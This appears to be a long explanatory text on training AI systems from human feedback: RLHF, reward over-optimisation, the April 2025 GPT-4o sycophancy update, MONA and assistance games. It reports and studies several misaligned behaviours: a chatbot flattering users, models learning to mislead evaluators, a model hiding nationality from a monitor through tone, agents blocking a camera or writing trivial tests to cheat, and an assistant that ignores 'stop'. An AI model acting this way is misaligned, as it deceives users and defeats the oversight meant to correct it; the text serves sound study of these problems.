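r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the imitator from the first stage and β is a constant. The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from the imitator. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the imitator to write a certain answer, the penalty for that answer is 2.3β. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to reduce over-optimisation, in which a policy finds answers that the reward model overrates.

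The labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where answers had to be based only on a given text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

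The small model in the first result didn't necessarily know more than the large one. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size. But GPT-3 wasn't trained to do what a user asks, and people who want an instruction followed will often prefer a weaker model that was. The result matters for outer alignment because changing the objective made more difference to the raters than a hundredfold increase in size.

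Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher here was a particular group of people. The labellers were judging responses to other people's requests, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time on average. Reward models trained on some of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the other labellers' choices with 69.6%. The models had therefore learned more than the taste of a few individuals, though all the labellers came through the same two contracting services and worked mostly in English.

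### Post-training in 2026

Post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text, now has many more stages than InstructGPT's three, and human comparisons play a smaller part in it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward: human feedback, answers that a program can verify, and rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model checks one at a time.

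Few developers describe their methods in enough detail to copy, but *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents all eight stages of a training recipe from Amazon. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples. Next comes reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, with rewards mostly from tests, known answers or a judge model. RLHF comes last because a learned reward for open-ended answers is the easiest to exploit, and a late stage gives the policy less time to do so.

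Even in that stage, Chang and colleagues used no new judgements, only a publicly available reward model and the prompts from an older human preference dataset. They describe Bradley-Terry scores as noisy because a higher score does not always mean a better answer. The reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints, so they left out prompts with such constraints. When they tried a more varied set of prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

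The stage did improve performance on the tasks it targeted. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. A language model judged the responses, so these figures reflect its preferences rather than those of human readers.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek went further and dropped the conventional reward model that gives each answer a single number. Programs check the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the policy itself judges each answer by reasoning with a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek claims that this makes the scores very robust and needs only a small set of human annotations. But if the same network writes and judges the answers, it may well miss some of its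 own errors.

DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models in this way and then merges them into a single student. The student writes its own answers, and the specialists supply the probabilities they would have given to each next token. The student therefore learns from experts in situations it has reached itself, much as in DAgger. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model that went through a similar final stage with twelve specialist teachers.

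## Rewards that favour what pleases the rater: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

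The raters of the simulated robot hand approved of a grasp that hadn't happened, and better depth cues fixed the problem. ChatGPT's users could read the whole of each answer they approved of, but it was much harder for them to judge whether its praise of them was deserved or its advice was good.

### What changed in the reward

After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave) and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and training makes answers with a higher combined reward more likely.

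The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

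A small shift in the weights on the reward signals can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a user asks about a plan to quit a job and sell candles. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the user signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the user signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it has 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more common.

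OpenAI described its account as an early assessment. The account doesn't include an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the data contributed. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

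The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the source of the new reward signal, so the test was not an independent check. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for people.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were judging it against the Model Spec as well as their own taste, but they were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive numbers over these vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

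OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, even when the A/B test looks good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early test phase for interested users. These measures help catch a bad model before release, but they don't change what training rewards. OpenAI did propose a change to the objective in its first post, where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

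### The copied picture

As with the robot hand, training rewarded the teacher's estimate of quality rather than quality itself. The gap between the two might be harmless in a random sample of answers, but reinforcement learning keeps moving the model towards answers that score well.

In Christiano's example, a learner asked to draw an original picture copies an existing one with a few changes. The learner needs only one picture to copy, but the teacher may have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure that it is original. Even a teacher who is better than the learner at drawing and at judging drawings can miss the copy.

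Flattery has a similar asymmetry. It takes one sentence to tell somebody that their business plan is brilliant, but finding out whether it is could take weeks of research, and the user has to rate the response before then.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this happens with reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to label enough data was too expensive, so they replaced the human teacher with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and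 scored the result with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To compare results, they needed a measure of how far the optimised policy had moved from where it started. They used the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers the new policy writes. This is the same log ratio that appears in InstructGPT's penalty, with π₀ as the starting policy. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R follows

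R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The starting policy has a score of zero. Roughly, α describes how much the gold score rises at first, and β describes how quickly further optimisation cancels that gain. Their values must be fitted to data and differ between the two methods.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula is d(1 − 0.1d). The score is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and falls back to 1.6 at d = 8. At d = 10 it is zero, so the policy is no better than before training, and at d = 12 it is −2.4, so the policy is worse. The proxy score generally keeps rising throughout, so a developer who sees only the proxy score gets no warning. The reinforcement learning formula behaves similarly, except that the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak instead of twice.

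Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. These predictions are stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

Part of the loss comes from noise. If the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better in true quality on average. This noise makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but it doesn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy gives higher scores to longer answers without limit. The policy then writes answers that are much too long, which Gao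 and colleagues had seen in other experiments.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the worked example, halving β moves the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and doubles its height. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data. A developer would need such a law to decide how many labels to buy.

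A larger policy didn't exploit a given proxy any faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring, but the paper tested only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The paper warns that its formulas may break down for models that can.

Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the logarithm in the formula. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

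In their experiment, Gao and colleagues treated the gold model as right by definition, so they measured only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. They acknowledge that there can be a second gap, between the labels and what people really want. The problem with the GPT-4o update probably came more from this second gap, because real users in the A/B test liked the model, and a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still have rewarded flattery.

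### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judged a model's answers on two tasks where the correct answers were known. They showed people answers written before and after the model's RLHF training, without saying which version wrote them.

In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

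Training raised the rate at which evaluators accepted answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
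| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When checking programs, the evaluators spent slightly more time after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. Before RLHF, the model often made up irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. For one problem, the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

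*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the code for the question-answering experiment. The training program cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. Under these conditions, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly.

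They repeated the training for the version with general chat preferences, but gave both models the full passage and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model without the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information explains much of the original result, but the choice of model or other details of the set-up seem to matter too.

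According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators often can't check a long text either. But the published paper doesn't mention the limited information and presents the training as standard practice. The programming result is less affected, though about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has yet repeated the human part of the study with the corrections.

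The false positive rates are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about what can happen when neither the learner nor the reward model can find out the right answer. Training then rewards persuasive writing, which here persuaded people who had the passage but only three minutes to use it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in production systems trained on user feedback.

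### Showing the teacher how the learner did it

One remedy for the copied picture is to show the teacher how the learner made it. If the learner looked at a particular painting while drawing, the developer can show the teacher that painting. This is much harder if the learner memorised the painting during training, because the copy is then spread across the network's weights.

The learner could also explain itself in words, but if the same rating rewards the explanation, training can make the explanation misleading too. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, the model's argument for its answer served as the explanation. They also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a network's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on the model trained with RLHF it did little better than guessing.

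*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of reasoning that only appears transparent. A language model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to accept it using only the rewritten version. A monitor reads everything the model writes and penalises any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. The model therefore scores higher if the rewritten version still conveys nationality in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

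After ordinary reinforcement learning, information about nationality did get through. The rewritten applications never mentioned nationality, but their tone depended on it. The summary was favourable for a Welsh applicant, who was labelled "accept" in the data, but for an English applicant with identical finances it emphasised how little money was left over each year. The monitor could read the full text but gave almost no penalties. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions became much less accurate, which shows that the model was using the hidden information.

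### Penalising distance from the start

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting policy worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from that policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. A penalty can keep the policy from going past the point where the gold score peaks, but the developer has to know where that point is, and the proxy score doesn't show it.

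Distance is also a crude measure of risk. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a lot, while large changes may leave both scores unchanged. A model trained on human writing probably doesn't need to change much to flatter, since that writing contains plenty of flattery.

Another option, as with Pong, is to keep retraining the reward model on new labels. Under some simplifying assumptions, retraining k times at equal distances adds βd log k to the reinforcement learning formula. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a policy that moves a distance of 10 would score about 0.8 with a single reward model and about 6.3 with four in succession. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it. Retraining also relies on the new labels being right, so it would help with over-long answers that raters dislike, but not with flattery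 that they enjoy.

### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues' own proposal, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes how rewards reach earlier actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA gives it credit only for

r(now) + approval(now),

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful the action will be later. The learner can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer beforehand.

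Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, shows the difference between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. The learner earns one point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when a box enters the hole in view of a camera, so the learner can normally score only once. But it can block the camera with one box and then put both boxes in the hole. Even if this takes 20 extra steps, the learner loses only 0.2 points for them and gains a full point for the second box. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the move that blocked the camera with this later point. With MONA, that move earns nothing unless the overseer approves of it, which the overseer has no reason to do.

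A third environment was a programming task in which the model wrote its own test cases, received a reward if they were correct, and then wrote code that had to pass them. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then wrote bad code that passed them. MONA's models scored lower on their own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones. In the loan task, MONA's model was about as accurate as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. In both tasks, models trained with either method received the same rewards at each step.

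*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version of the grid world. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of runs, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA cheated in 0.0% of runs and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

MONA's approval in that experiment came from a perfect overseer. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with approval that a model had learned from examples. In the best of these runs, the learner still didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath thinks this is because the learner was undertrained, as the pilot used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. His result doesn't yet show whether learned approval can be both safe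 and useful.

The protection also depends on approval not being based on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model would make from the summary. The learner soon began hiding nationality in the summary's tone again, because summaries that signalled nationality to the frozen copy earned more approval.

MONA gives up some performance for safety. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve the move in advance, so MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues still expect that MONA could go beyond human ability, and further than imitation can, because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have made. In January 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary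 for the systems of the time.

The MONA paper states explicitly that its method can't cure flattery. MONA cuts off later rewards, but a flattering answer gets its reward in a single step. The problem lies with the person giving the rating. AI critics might help that person spot flaws, and in an assistance game the AI would treat a thumbs-up as evidence of what the person wants rather than as the goal.

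OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction could penalise flattery that looked fine at the time, because people who followed bad advice will often know it by the time they give a rating a month later. Liang and colleagues made a related proposal in 2025, to show the rater a simulation of the answer's consequences. But Farquhar and colleagues argue against rewarding very capable systems for outcomes in this way, because it brings back the incentive to cheat in several steps. A chatbot rewarded for how satisfied its users are in a month could earn that reward by giving good advice, or by gradually making them dependent on its approval.

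## Inferring what a person wants: a building assistant in Minecraft

A model trained with RLHF can gain by misleading its raters. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from what people do.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, developed three ways to infer a reward function from behavior. They saw the reward function as the most transferable description of a task. For example, how much a driver cares about pedestrians, speed and red lights still applies on a new road, where a record of their steering on another road is not much use.

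### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose we know what the teacher does in every state, and call that action 1. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward function R explains this behaviour. The behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state. P₁ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to every other when the teacher takes the usual action, and Pₐ holds the same probabilities for action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the teacher keeps taking the usual action. The test is therefore whether, in any state, a different action would lead to better states on average.

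If every reward is zero, the test becomes 0 ≥ 0. A reward of zero therefore fits any behaviour, because every action scores the same. Doubling every reward in a valid answer also gives a valid answer. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it using rules of thumb. They preferred rewards that put the teacher's action well ahead of the next best one, and rewards that are zero in most states. These rules exclude the all-zero reward, but there is no particular reason to expect a person's real preferences to satisfy them. They also assumed that the teacher never makes a mistake.

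### Allowing for mistakes

Later methods replaced the perfect teacher with a noisily rational one, who usually chooses good actions and makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual formula is

P(a | s, θ) = exp(βQ(s, a; θ)) / (the sum of the same expression over all available actions).

Here θ stands for what the person wants, and Q(s, a; θ) is how much action a in state s is worth to someone who wants θ. β measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. At β = 0 they act at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best action. With two actions and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from RLHF, applied to people's actions instead of their stated preferences.

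Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot washes her wine glasses by hand ten evenings in a row, when she could have put them in the dishwasher. If she didn't care, she would choose each option half the time, and the probability of ten in a row would be about 0.1%. If washing by hand is worth 3 points more to her and β is 1, she chooses it 95% of the time, and the probability rises to about 62%. Her behaviour is about 630 times as likely under the second explanation, which makes the zero reward implausible.

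In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined this kind of evidence with a prior, the probabilities the learner gives to different reward functions before it sees any evidence. This produces a probability for each possible reward function instead of a single guess.

Some ambiguity remains, because a 3-point preference with β = 1 predicts exactly the same behaviour as a 1.5-point preference with β = 2. The owner may also wash her glasses by hand because she wrongly believes that her dishwasher scratches them. Noisy rationality allows for random slips but not for a mistake she makes every evening, so the learner would conclude that she likes washing up. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can't separate values from mistakes of this kind using behaviour alone.

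### The assistance game

Even perfect inference would leave two problems, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains with coffee. A robot that watches somebody in the morning may infer a reward for drinking coffee, but it should try to get coffee for the person, not for itself. IRL also assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there, but just making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach the robot to make it. It would learn more if the person showed it where the spare coffee is and if it could ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

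They proposed what is now usually called an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Both try to maximise

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps t = 1 to T.

- J is the expected return, the total reward the pair can expect.
- π_H is the person's policy, which can depend on θ. π_R is the assistant's policy, which can depend only on what the assistant has seen so far.
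- E is an average over the goals the person might have, weighted by the prior, and over chance events during the game.
- T is the number of steps, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps later counts for about 0.37.
- s_t is the state of the world at step t, h_t is the person's action and a_t is the assistant's.
- R is the shared reward function, and θ is the person's goal.

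Asking questions and responding to corrections can both raise J, even though the formula has no separate term for either. A question can be worth the step it takes if it keeps the assistant from building the wrong wall. If the person knocks down a block, that is evidence about θ, and an assistant that ignores it will probably lose more points. Fooling the person earns nothing by itself, because the reward depends on the true θ, not on whether the person approves.

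The person also has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each staple is worth 0.51 to the person and each paperclip 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will assume a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's, so the best demonstration isn't the one an expert working alone would give.

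They also tested this on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. It did best when it assumed the teacher was moderately reliable. It learned nothing from watching if it assumed the teacher acted randomly, and when it assumed the teacher was perfect, too many different reward functions predicted the same path.

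### Building a house without the plan

For years researchers solved assistance games only for tiny problems, because the assistant has to plan while keeping track of everything the person might want. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger problem based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks.

The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. The person can see a plan of a house, but the assistant can't. In each step, both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are legal at any moment. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each incorrect one. People had built the houses in an earlier study, and the researchers kept some back for testing. There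 are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier work had used fewer than 20.

An assistant can help here without knowing the whole plan. It can dig the foundation once the person has marked the outline, but it needs much more specific information before adding the decorations.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their assistant learned alongside a simulated person trained on recordings of real players. PPO could easily build a house when given the plan. Without the plan, the basic version built 0.0% of the house.

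An assistant that places a block correctly with probability p gains p − (1 − p) points per block on average, which is positive only if p is more than a half. Early in training, almost every block is wrong, so the easiest thing to learn from the rewards is to stop placing blocks. The assistant can't discover that placing blocks is worthwhile until it learns to guess the plan, which it must do from the rewards alone. The rewards are also noisy because they include points from the person's actions and because even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.

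The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and trained it separately to place correct blocks. With these changes, it built 7.2% of the house. But they warn that rewarding only the assistant's actions could be dangerous, because an assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself. The shared reward doesn't create this incentive.

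### Prediction and planning

AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and similar games. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations, which it can do because it is given the rules, including what counts as winning. A building assistant isn't given the person's goal or next actions, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both.

The network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

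- the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- promising actions for the assistant
- an estimate of the total reward still to come

To simulate one step, the planner picks an action for the assistant and draws the person's action from the predictions. It then averages the reward over the possible houses. If the network gives a 70% probability to stone in an empty cell, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. At 40% the expected reward is −0.2, and the planner will usually choose a different action.

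The main advantage is in training, where the training program has access to the true plan, though the assistant doesn't, and can directly correct the network's prediction for every cell. The network no longer has to discover the plan from points won and lost. The program corrects predictions of the person's actions in the same way, and the network learns to suggest actions from the planner's choices.

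Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 games with new houses and the same simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The results were about the same with the planner switched off after training, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game. But memory was essential. In a separate test, a network that couldn't remember earlier steps made slightly more mistakes than correct placements.

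### Simulated people and real ones

The simulated person in that table finished only about 71% of the house alone, while real people nearly finished theirs. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared several ways of simulating a person. Their human data came from 18 games played by five people, and in half of the games an experienced player acted as the assistant. The log loss in the table below is for predictions of what real people did when playing alone.

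| Simulated person | Log loss | House completed after 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisily rational, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planner, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning plus planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational model built far too quickly and predicted people worst. Assistants trained with it or with the AlphaZero model also did worst when paired with other simulated people. The cloned model predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors compounded, as they did for the cloned karts. The model that combined cloning and planning came closest to real players overall. These results are a problem for the usual way of making IRL solvable, which is to assume that people are noisily rational. That assumption described people poorly even in a game with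 a clear goal.

When the combined model simulated the person, AssistanceZero cut the person's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced player, much as a language model is trained in supervised fine-tuning, built only 2.9%.

After a practice round, sixteen participants each built the same house four times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order varied between participants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke a single extra block, it removed the others.

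This is a small study, and it didn't include an assistant trained with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that it would be hard to ask raters whether a single step to the left was better than a step up. The study supports assistance games over imitation in Minecraft, but doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF.

### What the designers still have to supply

The assistant needs a prior over people's goals and an accurate model of how people act on them. In Minecraft, the designers took the prior from a collection of houses and much of the model from recordings of players. They could also compute an exact reward for every possible goal by counting correct blocks.

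Training an adviser this way would require a large set of things clients might want and a way to score advice against each of them. This is easier than knowing in advance what a particular client wants. But scoring the advice still requires writing down what makes it good for a given client, and that is the problem that led researchers to learn from teachers.

The basic model also assumes that the person's goal never changes. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), a Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell calls this a simplification and says the model does not describe the world accurately. He also argues that a mistake about physics is usually less serious than a mistake about the objective. A robot that misjudges the weight of a block can find out by lifting it, but a robot with the wrong objective may see no evidence that its objective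 is wrong.

### When the assistant is sure

Much of the safety case for assistance games depends on the assistant being uncertain about what the person wants. Suppose an action is worth 10 points if the person wants it and −10 if not, and the person reliably says no to unwanted actions. If the assistant is 60% sure that the person wants the action, acting right away is worth 2 points on average and asking first is worth 6. At 99%, asking adds only 0.1 points. If a question takes up half a point's worth of the person's time, the assistant asks at 60% and acts without asking at 99%.

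The usual objection is that the assistant then defers to the person only while it is unsure what they want. This does no harm if the assistant's conclusion is right. But an assistant with a wrong model of people can become just as certain of a false conclusion, and then it has little reason to ask.

The assistant may not even stop when told to. Suppose it assumes that 5% of the person's instructions are mistakes. If it was 60% sure that the person wanted an action, hearing "stop" lowers that probability to about 7%. If it was 99% sure, the probability falls only to 84%, so it treats the instruction as a probable mistake and carries on.

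*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026), a theoretical paper, gives an example where even moderate confidence is too much. A person and a robot have two blocks left to add to a stack of two. They can make a tall shape, with one block on top of the stack and one beside it, or a wide shape, with both beside it. The person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out 75% sure that the person wants the tall one.

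The person puts a block beside the stack. The robot reasons that somebody who wanted the wide shape would always do this, while somebody who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, because the order doesn't matter. This raises its estimate that the person wants the wide shape from 25% to 40%. That is still under half, so the robot puts the last block on top, which finishes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have finished the tall shape by putting its block at the side. In this game, if the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape before the person moves, the person can't get the wide one built, wherever they put their block.

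They reply to the objection by arguing that the robot should read the action as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted the tall shape and thought about what the robot would conclude would place a block on top, since that leaves no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean the wide shape. The person can then correct the robot whatever it believed at the start, unless it was completely certain.

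The proof assumes that the person knows the robot's starting beliefs and reasons perfectly about how it will interpret each action. It also assumes that each goal has its own action that identifies it without any disadvantage to the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the idea on this block-building example, without human participants. They argue that a robot which responds more strongly to people's actions gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That seems right for a user who has learned the convention, but someone who wants the tall shape and has never thought about signals may well start with the block at the side and get the wide shape.

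### A guarantee for repeated play

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the other theoretical paper from that month, studies whether a person and an assistant can learn to cooperate efficiently when they start without a shared language. The two play the same game many times. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the previous round's, and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward.

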